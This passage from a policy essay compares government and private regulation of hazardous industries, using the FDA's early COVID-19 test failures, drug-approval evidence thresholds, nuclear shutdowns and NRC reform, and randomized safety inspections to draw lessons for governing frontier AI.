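| 24 February | The laboratories' association urges the FDA to let some of them use tests they have developed themselves |
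| 26 February | The FDA lets laboratories run CDC's test without one faulty component |
| 28 February | CDC sends out working kits |
| 29 February | The FDA authorizes a second test, from New York State, and lets qualified laboratories start using their own tests before it reviews them |

Official accounts of what went wrong with the kits changed over time. HHS Office of the General Counsel's *Summary of the Findings* (2020) blamed probable contamination at CDC. An FDA official who had visited the CDC laboratories in February also concluded that the design was sound. But CDC's later investigation, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, found that contamination explained the problem with only one component. Another had a design flaw that could produce a positive signal when no virus was present. The FDA had therefore missed the design flaw both when it authorized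 the test and when it looked for the fault.

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) reported that CDC had tested fewer than 1,200 people by 29 February, when tens of thousands of Americans had probably caught the virus. The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report about a Republican administration, but the nonpartisan reviews describe much the same failure. The reviews disagree more about whether the FDA's rules made it worse.

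In the FDA's defence, GAO reports the agency as saying that no developer except CDC sent it test results from patient samples until the end of February. Samples were scarce, and changing the rules could not have increased the number of infected patients to take them from. In an HHS OIG survey, 173 of the 226 developers that had tried to get material for checking their tests said it was at least somewhat challenging.

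But the FDA did decide how many patient samples a developer needed. On 29 February it began recommending fewer of them and accepting more artificial samples, which laboratories make by adding viral material to human specimens. It later authorized 59 tests based on artificial samples. Within a week, seven laboratories had told the FDA that they would start testing under the new policy, and by 11 May, 245 had told it so. One developer told HHS OIG that the obstacles before 29 February had been too high for it to apply, and many laboratories hadn't known they could apply. The shortage of samples would have delayed other tests under any rules, but the FDA's requirements very probably delayed them further, though nobody has established by how much.

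South Korea's regulators avoided relying on one test. On 27 January, a senior health official told a group of companies that the country urgently needed a test and promised them quick approval (The Japan Times, 2020). The government authorized the first company's test on 4 February, the same day the FDA authorized the CDC's, and a second company's soon after. Choi reported in *New Coronavirus Testing at Private Hospitals from the 7th* that the first test would go to private medical institutions. South Korea's government also had the power to block tests, but it differed in recruiting several makers before it knew whether any of their tests would work.

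### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

Many of the tests that the FDA allowed without prior review also had problems. Of the first seven laboratories to use the policy of 29 February, one withdrew its test because of contamination, and three others had tests with design or validation problems. HHS OIG also cites a later FDA analysis that found such problems in 82 of 125 tests developed by laboratories.

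The rollout of antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, went worse. On 16 March the FDA let developers sell them without any review, and by the end of April there were 164 commercial ones on the market. Some performed badly, and others came with false claims that they could diagnose a current infection or had FDA approval. GAO found that the FDA eventually removed more than 260 commercial antibody tests from its list, either because their makers hadn't fixed serious problems or because they hadn't applied for authorization in time. FDA officials later called their policy "flawed". Many of these companies, all rushing into the same market, failed at once even though nobody had imposed a common design on them.

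The problems found in 82 of 125 tests also suggest how much the United States risked by depending on one. If every new test has a 66% chance of a problem, a country with one test has a 66% chance of having no sound test. With five independent tests the chance is 12%, and with ten it is 1.5%. The benefit of having several tests is smaller than these figures imply, because new tests aren't fully independent. New York, for instance, won authorization for its test using CDC's design and data. The danger is also smaller than the figures imply, since a problem with a test's design or validation doesn't always make it useless. And in a country with ten such tests, some patients will almost certainly get results from a faulty one.

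Still, in the first weeks of an epidemic, a few unreliable tests are probably less harmful than hardly any testing. The February failure therefore fits the case in which a shared failure is worse than separate ones. That judgement depends on how much harm the delay did, and the harm from regulators' delays is hard to estimate even in ordinary times.

### Leaving, checking and paying

American laboratories had no other regulator to turn to in February 2020. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* treats this lack of alternatives as a general defect of government regulation, and asks how many other things of similar value society leaves to a monopoly. But a company that can choose its regulator may choose the least demanding one, while the danger falls on other people. Government can also offer a limited choice of regulator. In March, the FDA let states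 authorize tests that laboratories within their borders developed and used, and GAO counted eight states and one territory that did so.

The premise about watchfulness has some support in the law. GAO notes that an authorized test could qualify for protection from lawsuits, so FDA authorization partly replaced scrutiny by the courts. Authorization also replaced some scrutiny by buyers. One developer that started selling its test before authorization told HHS OIG that insurers wouldn't pay for it.

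But the rules required laboratories to check each new CDC kit before using it on patients, even though the kits were authorized, and the laboratories discovered the fault within days. The HHS Office of the General Counsel found no evidence that the suspected contamination had given any patient a wrong result. Meanwhile, people bought poor antibody tests that had no approval. Buyers who can't judge a product for themselves aren't very watchful to begin with, so a regulator can't make them much less so.

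The FDA was less watchful than the laboratories. It assumed that dozens of them were using CDC's test and first learned otherwise from the news media. When it asked CDC on 21 February, CDC assured it that seven public health laboratories and CDC's own facilities were meeting the country's needs. The FDA normally dealt with test developers rather than the laboratories using the tests, so it relied on CDC to report how well CDC's own faulty test was working.

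A private company that had sold these kits might have lost its customers and perhaps its business. CDC and the FDA faced no such threat, and HHS, the department above them, has been slow to change. In 2022 HHS OIG recommended that the FDA work with other agencies on lessons for a national testing strategy, and the FDA agreed. GAO's *HHS Needs a Coordinated National Approach for Diagnostic Testing for Pandemic Threats* (2025) found that HHS had established neither such a strategy nor a national forum to coordinate testing. CDC has done somewhat better. In 2022 it finalized the emergency response framework it had been using in draft when the pandemic began, and added guidance on managing laboratories during an emergency.

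Bankruptcy, though, is a weak threat to a judgment-proof company like the one in the example. Governments can also close a failed agency, as the United States did with the Atomic Energy Commission, but they rarely do, and the staff often move to the successor, so any one official faces little threat. On this premise, the difference between companies and agencies is too small to support the argument, because neither would bear anything close to the full damage of a disaster.

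### When the regulator itself is the threat

The remaining premise is about misuse of power. The pandemic provides a small example, although it concerns control over information, not the regulation of companies. On 25 February 2020, a CDC official warned the public that the virus would cause "significant disruption" to everyday life. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee reports that the White House then insisted on approving CDC's briefings and guidance and did not let the agency hold public briefings from March through June. The White House already had this control over an agency people relied on for warnings.

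The fear is much greater with AI, because an agency that could stop any frontier model would need to know what the most capable models can do, and it might also decide who could build or use them. A government could try to stay in power by using the agency to deny its opponents the best systems or to make developers help with surveillance, which would make the agency more dangerous than the companies it was supposed to control.

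*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts lobbying by threatened professions, which is a milder danger. For example, a profession might get a central regulator to require a licensed human to review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. The paper accepts that one can argue against anyone having absolute control over AI development, but says that nobody is currently offering it.

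The reply to the larger fear is that unregulated companies could gain the same power. The same paper says that frontier AI firms could have great influence over politics and regulation, and that their models will probably do a significant share of the world's thinking. A company in that position could spy on its users or try to sway elections, and without a regulator outsiders might not find out. Even without an AI regulator, the state can put pressure on a company or seize its computers under other laws. But a government that misused its regulator would already command the police and the army, which a company would have to overcome in order to rule.

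An invented example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose each of ten developers has a 1% chance each year of using AI to seize power, so the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. A regulator cuts each developer's chance to 0.2%, and the total to 2%, but creates a new chance that the government will use the regulator to seize power. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the regulator reduces the danger as long as this new chance is below about 7.7% a year. If a seizure of power by the state would be three times as bad, perhaps because it would be harder to reverse, the limit falls to about 2.5%. Nobody can measure these chances, so people who trust companies and people who trust governments can each choose numbers that support their view.

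How much harm a failed regulator can do also depends on its design. An agency can have the power to halt a model's release without having its own copy of the model or any say over who uses it. Splitting these powers between separate bodies would make each body less useful to a would-be tyrant, but it would also make the regulator worse at its job. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists, among possible safeguards, giving models to the government before release so that it can test them for national security risks. An agency without that access would have to rely on the developer's account of how its model behaves, much as the FDA relied on the CDC's account of how many laboratories were testing.

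## The cost of regulators that are too cautious

The FDA was too cautious when it allowed only one coronavirus test until the end of February 2020. Officials who approve products have a personal reason to err this way. If a medicine kills people, the victims' families can name them and Congress can ask who approved it. But people who die waiting for a good medicine that arrives three years late rarely know that it would have saved them. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticize drug approvals but had never investigated a failure to approve a drug.

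| | The product is good | The product is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator allows it | Correct decision | Error of laxity, with victims whom people can usually name |
| The regulator stops or delays it | Error of excess caution, with victims whom people usually can't name | Correct decision |

Suppose a product has probability p of being dangerous. Approving a dangerous product does harm H, and blocking a good one does harm D. Approval does less expected harm if pH is less than (1 − p)D, which means p is below D / (D + H). If the two harms are equal, the regulator should approve any product that is more likely to be good than dangerous. If a bad approval does nine times as much harm as a bad rejection, the regulator should approve only when p is below 10%.

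Suppose the harms are equal, but the public blames officials for nine-tenths of the harm from bad approvals and only a tenth of the harm from bad rejections. An official who wants to minimize blame will also approve only when p is below 10%. Products with a risk between 10% and 50% then stay off the market, although approving them would benefit society on average.

Some pressures make regulators less cautious. The company applying for approval knows what a delay costs it and will complain. Patients sometimes organize too. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to new drugs, and over the next few years the agency opened quicker routes for drugs against deadly diseases. Officials are probably also less cautious about a plant that is already running, because closing it would put identifiable workers out of work. Japan's regulators knew of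 the danger at Fukushima and left the plant running.

### How much proof a medicine needs

From 1938, American companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. In 1962, Congress also required proof that new drugs worked, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) sets out the critics' case against the FDA. The economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the 1962 change remains central to that case.

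Peltzman counted an average of 42 new chemical entities a year (drugs with a single active chemical that nobody had sold before) from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. The fall could have benefited patients if the missing drugs were ineffective, so Peltzman checked whether doctors kept prescribing new drugs as they gained experience with them. He found little sign that many more ineffective drugs had reached the market before the 1962 law than after it. He concluded that the law had mainly kept out useful drugs, and that patients' net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on their spending on medicines.

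Both steps can be disputed. The number of new drugs might have fallen even without the law, because thalidomide had frightened companies as well as legislators, and the easiest discoveries may already have been made by 1962. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that drug research had also become less productive in Britain, though by less than in the United States, which suggests that the American law explains only part of the fall. Doctors' prescriptions are also weak evidence that a drug works, since many patients get better anyway and their doctors may credit the drug. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 products that had gone on sale between 1938 and 1962, it found 1,051 ineffective. Many of those were copies or combinations of other drugs, not the new chemicals that Peltzman counted, but the number casts doubt on the idea that doctors were weeding out useless drugs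 by themselves.

Thalidomide is a poor argument for the 1962 law, because the FDA had kept the drug off the American market under the previous law. Policymakers nevertheless gave studies like Peltzman's an "exceedingly chilly reception", according to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website. More recently, the economist Casey Mulligan argued in *Peltzman Revisited* that the accelerated approval of coronavirus vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The vaccines' makers had tested them on tens of thousands of volunteers, so their approval is better evidence for deciding quickly than for demanding less proof.

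The right amount of proof may also differ between diseases. In a randomized trial, some patients get the new drug and others get an existing treatment or a placebo. The drug passes if its patients do better than the others by more than luck would easily explain. The usual threshold gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing. Allowing a higher chance lets through more useless drugs but rejects fewer good ones.

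In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) looked for the threshold that minimizes expected harm to patients. They estimated the relative harm of the two errors from a study of the burden of disease in the United States in 2010. The best threshold was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and which they treated as having no existing therapy. The version published in 2019, with Leah Isakov as a coauthor, gave a range of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, a much less deadly disease. By this measure, the usual threshold is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

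A simplified calculation shows why the thresholds differ so much. Suppose half of all candidate drugs work, and the trial is large enough that a working drug has an 80% chance of passing at the usual threshold.

| Which error does more harm | Best threshold | Chance of rejecting a drug that works |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a working drug, by five times | 20% | 2.4% |
| Neither | 8% | 8% |
| Approving a useless drug, by five times | 2.4% | 20% |

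These figures depend heavily on the assumption that half of the candidates work. If only one in five works, the best threshold in the first row falls from 20% to about 9%, and if only one in ten works, it falls to about 5%. When fewer candidates work, a larger share of the drugs that pass do so by luck.

Disease statistics also leave out some of the harm that useless drugs do. Patients and insurers pay for them. And once a drug is on sale, fewer patients will join a trial in which they might get a placebo, so doctors may take years to discover that it doesn't work. Counting these harms would lower the best thresholds. But the FDA has traditionally asked for two successful trials, and with a 2.5% threshold a useless drug has only a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both. For deadly diseases with no treatment, the case for accepting weaker proof is strong, although nobody should take 27.9% as the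 exact answer.

### Deaths from closing reactors

After the Fukushima accident, Japan's other reactors stopped, and power companies replaced them with fossil fuels and raised their prices. Prices rose by different amounts because some regions had depended on nuclear power more than others. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) used these differences to estimate how the higher prices affected health. It found that people used less electricity when it cost more, and that more people died in very cold weather as a result.

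The 2019 draft, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated that ending nuclear production contributed to at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with about 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country was similar, the total was about 4,600. In a brief on the draft, the Cato Institute (2020) compared these deaths with an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation around Fukushima and about 130 that radiation will eventually cause. Neidell and colleagues concluded in the draft that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself.

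That comparison doesn't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because the shutdown could only prevent another accident, and nobody knows how many lives that saved. The published abstract omits the comparison. Evacuating some people, particularly the old and ill, may have been a separate error of excess caution, but radiation would presumably have killed more people if everyone had stayed.

Regulators also made only part of the decision to keep Japan's reactors shut. The reactors regularly stop for inspection, and after the accident national politicians and local governors were reluctant to let them restart. A new safety regulator opened in September 2012, and its stricter standards took effect in July 2013. Most of the deaths in the estimate therefore followed from political decisions.

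Germany's nuclear phase-out was even more clearly political. Angela Merkel's government shut eight of the country's seventeen reactors in 2011, and parliament set dates for closing the rest. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

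Jarvis and colleagues put the cost to society of Germany's nuclear phase-out at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. Their 2019 draft had estimated $12 billion a year. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) reported that over 70% of that came from 1,100 extra deaths a year, which implies a value of nearly $8 million per life. The lower published estimate still makes the phase-out look like an expensive mistake. But it was made by elected politicians whose voters were afraid of nuclear power, not by regulators, and a better nuclear regulator would not have prevented it.

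### The American order to approve reactors faster

On 23 May 2025, US President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), to make the regulator less cautious. He wants to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050, and in the order he accuses the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of protecting Americans from "the most remote risks" without considering how this harms them. One of those harms is pollution from other sources of energy, and the German study supports Trump on that point.

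The order also states that the United States authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but has since authorized only two that have entered commercial operation. Like Peltzman's count of new drugs, this comparison doesn't separate the regulator's effect from the effects of other changes. From the 1970s, growth in electricity demand slowed, interest rates rose, and utilities cancelled dozens of reactors. The NRC's changing requirements added to construction costs, but the number of reactors it could license also depended on how many companies applied to build.

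Trump ordered the NRC to propose a complete revision of its rules within nine months and finish it within 18, by 23 November 2026. The new rules must give the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping those fees. The cap removes any financial reason to drag out a review. But if the NRC reaches the cap before it understands a design, it has to finish the review at its own expense, reject the application, or approve a design it doesn't understand.

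The order also makes "facilitating nuclear power" part of the NRC's mission. Congress had moved in that direction in 2024, when it told the NRC not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. The order's wording could mean that the NRC must count the benefits of a reactor or that it must increase the number of reactors. Counting the benefits would correct an omission, since any sensible threshold takes D into account. A duty to increase the number of reactors would bring back the dual mandate that Congress ended in 1974.

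The rewrite has missed its deadline. The NRC began several dozen rulemakings after the order (Martucci, 2026, *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table*), but it was still proposing major rules in the summer of 2026, including a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects the work to run well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

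In October 2026, the NRC finalized its first major reactor rule under the order. Companies can now support an application with test data from demonstration reactors run by the Department of Energy or the Department of War (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). They must still meet the NRC's own requirements and identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and the commercial plant. This avoids repeated work, but if NRC staff come to trust either department's results too readily, they could miss a fault that the department also missed.

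Another October rule speeds up hearings for people who object to a licence. Hearings used to wait for the NRC's technical review and often took years. They will now run alongside the review, and the NRC aims to finish most in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule* (2026). The standards for a licence stay the same, so cutting this delay seems unlikely to reduce safety much. However, objectors may have to argue their case before they have seen the staff's full analysis.

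*NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in November the NRC narrowed the work of its independent committee of reactor experts to novel designs and other issues that matter most for safety. That is sensible if officials can tell in advance which issues those are. The reactors at Fukushima had an old, familiar design, and the danger came from the site.

The most disputed proposal would loosen the rules on small doses of radiation. Present rules require nuclear plants to keep doses below fixed limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the second requirement but keep the limits, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026). The second requirement rests on the linear no-threshold model, which holds that any dose adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Pappas (2026), in *How could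 loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains that scientists struggle to tell cancers caused by low doses from other cancers.

Suppose a plant exposes 1,000 neighbours to the public limit of 100 millirem a year, about ten chest X-rays, and could cut this to 10. On the usual no-threshold estimate, the cut would prevent about one fatal cancer every 22 years. At $10 million per life, that is worth $450,000 a year, but if small doses are harmless, it is worth nothing. Requiring a precaution that costs $5 million a year would therefore be too cautious on either assumption, while ignoring one that costs $50,000 a year would mean betting that the no-threshold model is wrong. The NRC could have made "reasonably" less vague by attaching a dollar figure to it. Nieh says that the change removes ambiguity without lowering safety standards. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned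 Scientists warns that parts of the proposal could permit higher doses in some cases, though still below the limit.

Former regulators mostly object to who is now directing the NRC. In *The Importance of Maintaining Nuclear Safety* (2025), a letter to Congress supported by 27 former senior regulators, former NRC chairman Burns and former commissioner Ostendorff favour a more efficient NRC. But they object to the dismissal of a commissioner and to the involvement of the White House budget office and Trump's Department of Government Efficiency, which have little nuclear expertise. They also warn that one serious accident could wreck the expansion of nuclear power, as Three Mile Island set the industry back for years.

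Some of the critics want more reactors and a reformed NRC, though former officials naturally defend the system they ran. Burns, Ahn and colleagues (2025), for example, argue in *Trump is Gutting the NRC* that nuclear power can't grow unless the public trusts its regulator. Nieh told Murphy that the NRC has lost no independence. The NRC's safety record will not settle the argument soon. Even if the new rules raised the chance of a serious accident tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year, the country's 94 or so reactors would average about one such accident a century.

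### When nobody knows the worst case

The German estimate depends on how bad an accident could be. If the worst accident would cost €200 billion, a phase-out costing €3 billion a year would be justified only if each of the eight closed reactors had at least a 1 in 530 chance of such an accident every year. Counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima, there had been roughly one meltdown for every 3,000 years of reactor operation worldwide by 2011, and not all of them did damage on that scale. But if the worst accident would cost €2 trillion, a chance of 1 in 5,300 would be enough to justify the phase-out.

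For a new technology, both the size of the worst accident and its probability may be unknown. If a technology has operated for a combined 1,000 years without a catastrophe, the probability of one could still be as high as 0.3% a year, by the usual statistical standard. If a catastrophe could cause $10 trillion in losses, the expected harm could be anywhere from almost nothing to $30 billion a year. A drug trial can narrow this kind of uncertainty by counting the patients who get better or worse, but nobody can run a trial to measure how often a technology causes a global catastrophe.

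The formula for approval also gives no answer when both approval and a ban could lead to unlimited harm. The highest acceptable probability of danger, D / (D + H), falls towards zero as H grows, so under the formula the regulator should never approve anything that carries any chance of unlimited harm. But a ban can carry such a chance too. Forbidding research on dangerous pathogens might prevent a laboratory escape, or it might prevent the vaccine that would have stopped a natural pandemic.

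A regulator can still ask whether it would learn enough from a particular delay to justify the wait. Suppose a year of testing an AI model costs society $20 billion in lost benefits and has a 50% chance of detecting a fault that would otherwise cause $10 trillion of harm. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above 0.4%. At 1%, testing prevents $50 billion of harm on average, and at 0.1% it prevents only $5 billion. Someone who shares Hinton's fears would order the test and someone who agrees with LeCun would not, even if they accepted all the other numbers.

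## Government agencies as regulators

Government agencies can give orders that companies have to obey. This matters because an order to test an AI model for a year protects nobody if the developer can ignore it. Agency inspectors can enter a plant without an invitation, and a manager who defies them risks a fine, closure of the plant or, in serious cases, prison. If a company rejects a private inspector's advice, the inspector can usually only withhold approval.

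An agency also owes a duty to everyone, not just to a plant's customers. Officials sometimes fail in that duty, as they did at Fukushima, but neighbours can at least complain to their representatives or go to court. An inspector who works for the company isn't accountable to them in the same way.

Governments are also better placed to handle secrets. A company will hesitate to show its designs to a body that its competitors help to run, whereas an agency can demand the designs and punish any official who leaks them. Governments can also base rules on their own secret information. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires nuclear power plants to be able to fight off an attack of a particular size and skill. It uses intelligence reports to define the attack and keeps the details from the public.

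### Inspections by lottery

These powers matter only if inspections make people safer, which is hard to determine. Inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has just been hurt there, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, and comparing the two groups can make inspections look useless. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector comes, so comparing a workplace before and after a visit can make inspections look more effective than they are.

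California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, gave researchers a way around both problems. From 1996 to 2006, it randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 that were not chosen, matched by industry, part of the state and, as closely as possible, size. The study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than the companies' own safety logs, because inspectors often make a company keep fuller records, which can look like a rise in injuries.

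Injuries at the inspected firms fell 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of compensation claims fell 26%. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported signs that the fall in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied. The researchers also looked for harm to the businesses and found none distinguishable from chance.

| Effect of an inspection on | Best estimate | 95% range |
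|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

Based on the employment figures, inspections probably did not eliminate more than about one job in 200. The sales figures are much less certain, and inspections could have reduced sales by several per cent. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had gone out of business, compared with 5.6% of the others.

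Levine estimated very roughly that each inspection saved society $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years. Levine reached that figure by assuming that all injury costs fell by 26%, as compensation costs did. If they fell only by the same percentage as the number of injuries, the saving would be about $86,000.

The experiment was weaker than a fully randomized one. Cal/OSHA chose the inspected firms at random, but according to the Department of Labor's review of the study, the researchers did not know which firms had been in the lottery, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip a firm that the lottery had picked. The two groups had similar injuries beforehand, so the department rated the evidence as "moderate".

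The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that chose workplaces for inspection by lottery, and they knew which had been chosen and which had not. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that paid for the work, covers 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. The chosen workplaces had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than the others did, over the year of the inspection and the next three. About a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected. For the rest, the estimated reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection.

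That result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, since chance alone would produce one as large about 7% of the time. But inspectors visited 24% of the workplaces not picked for inspection within three years anyway, which makes inspections look less effective than they were. Each visit cost the government about $3,400, so it spent roughly $4,250 for each serious injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on repairs. Inspections again showed no significant effect on sales, jobs or business survival.

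Inspections therefore probably prevent some injuries, though perhaps closer to 4% than 9%, and there is no sign that they destroy jobs. Both studies also leave out any firm that took more care just because an inspector might come.

Neither study can show whether inspectors prevent catastrophes, which are too rare for statistical comparison. Everyday safety is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, it had gone seven years without an injury that made a worker miss a day of work. Inspectors who can get a manager to put a guard on a saw can presumably also get a manager to test a valve that helps prevent an explosion, but only if they know that the valve matters.

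### When the government owns the plant

A government could go further and own the dangerous plant, the last step on the scale of state power that Djankov and colleagues proposed. No shareholders would press the managers for profit, and the plant would no longer be judgment-proof, because the state can pay for almost any accident. But fines would deter much less, because if the state owned the example company, a $100 million fine for skipping the precaution would only move taxpayers' money from one public account to another.

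*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) argues that public managers have more reason than private ones to break the rules. A private utility can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a public one has to persuade politicians to raise rates. A regulator can't credibly threaten to close a city's only water supply or, in the paper's example, the US Navy. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of legal fights over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then got an exemption from Congress.

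To test the argument, they compared public and private bodies that do the same work under the same rules. They used 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals covered by the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 larger water utilities covered by the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

| | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules | About 9% more likely | Yes |
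| Serious or persistent air violations | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report on water | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment after an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| A fine after an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The differences are consistent but small. In any year, a public power plant or hospital was about one percentage point more likely than a private one to be breaking the air rules. A public water utility committed about one more health violation every 50 years than a private one, and missed about one more test or report every five or six years. The missed tests and reports are better evidence of how well a utility is managed than the health violations are, since a utility's water source can be dirty through no fault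 of its own.

The evidence that regulators punish public bodies less is weaker, because only the result for fines is significant. Konisky and Teodoro defend the other two results by noting that their data cover nearly every facility, not just a sample. That is a fair defence for describing those years, but not for predicting what regulators will do next. When they widened the air comparison to all kinds of facility, the gap in violations was also no longer significant. Public hospitals may also have older equipment than private ones, which the study does not measure, although it allows for local poverty and unemployment. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

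If public ownership does not prevent safety failures, the profit motive may not be what causes them. Around 2000, about half of America's nuclear reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money. The economist Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), compared the reactors that changed hands with those that did not, before and after the sales. She found that safety did not get worse, and by some measures it improved.

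A likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut, so an owner that sells electricity at market prices gains from careful maintenance that prevents faults. The financial incentive to prevent a disaster is much weaker when the damage would cost more than the owner has. Most of the previous owners were also private companies, so Hausman mainly compared two kinds of private owner rather than state and private ownership. The NRC also inspected all the reactors throughout, so her result is evidence that profit-seeking owners can run reactors safely under an outside regulator, but not that they would do so without one.

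### The leak at Pirbright

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out on a farm in Surrey, in southern England. The strain was an old one that survived only in laboratories. Two organisations were working with it on a shared site at Pirbright, a few miles away: the Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded research laboratory, and Merial, a private vaccine maker. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated and concluded that live virus had probably leaked from the site's old drains and that builders' vehicles had probably carried contaminated soil out to the road. The disease reached eight farms or other premises before the authorities stopped it.

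The environment ministry, Defra, licensed and inspected both laboratories and was also a major customer of the institute. The investigators found that the site's users had disagreed about who should maintain the drains. If Defra's inspectors had insisted on new ones, their own ministry might have had to pay part of the bill. This gave the inspectors a financial reason to hold back, though nobody has proved that they acted on it.

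The government asked Bill Callaghan, who had chaired the commission in charge of the HSE, to review the rules. In December 2007 he proposed a single system for human and animal pathogens, with the HSE inspecting laboratories and enforcing the rules. The government agreed, and the HSE soon took over the inspections from Defra. The inspectors no longer worked for the laboratory's customer, but one part of government was still regulating another, with the difficulties that Konisky and Teodoro describe.

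### Independent of whom?

Callaghan's reform made the inspectors independent of the people who paid for the laboratory's work. People also call a regulator independent when politicians can't overrule it. Japan's regulators before Fukushima had neither kind of independence. A regulator can also have only one kind. For example, an agency might accept no favours from companies, but its head might lose the job after refusing a licence that the government wants.

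Legal independence does little for an agency that lacks money and expertise. The NRC collects most of its budget in fees from the companies it regulates, but Congress decides how much it may spend, so the companies can't cut its funding, though Congress can. Expertise is harder to secure because the people who best understand reactors or AI models have usually worked for companies that build them. Hiring these people risks what Kwak calls cultural capture, but an agency that refuses to hire them has to rely more on what the companies tell it.

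Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty that most countries with nuclear power have joined, requires each country to give its nuclear regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff. Each country must also ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Many governments own reactors, and the rule on bodies that use nuclear energy means they cannot comply just by moving the regulator from the energy ministry to the state power company.

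The Convention on Nuclear Safety does little to protect regulators from politicians. It doesn't stop a prime minister who wants more reactors from choosing the regulator's head or dismissing one who gets in the way. It also has no penalties. Member countries review one another's reports at regular meetings, and fear of embarrassment is meant to make them comply. Japan had belonged to the convention for more than a decade when the Fukushima accident happened, and it had still not separated its nuclear regulator from the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

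### Trump v. Slaughter

American law used to protect many regulators from politicians by limiting the reasons a president could fire them. Congress did this for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, in 1914, and for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when it created that agency in 1974. A president could fire members of either commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

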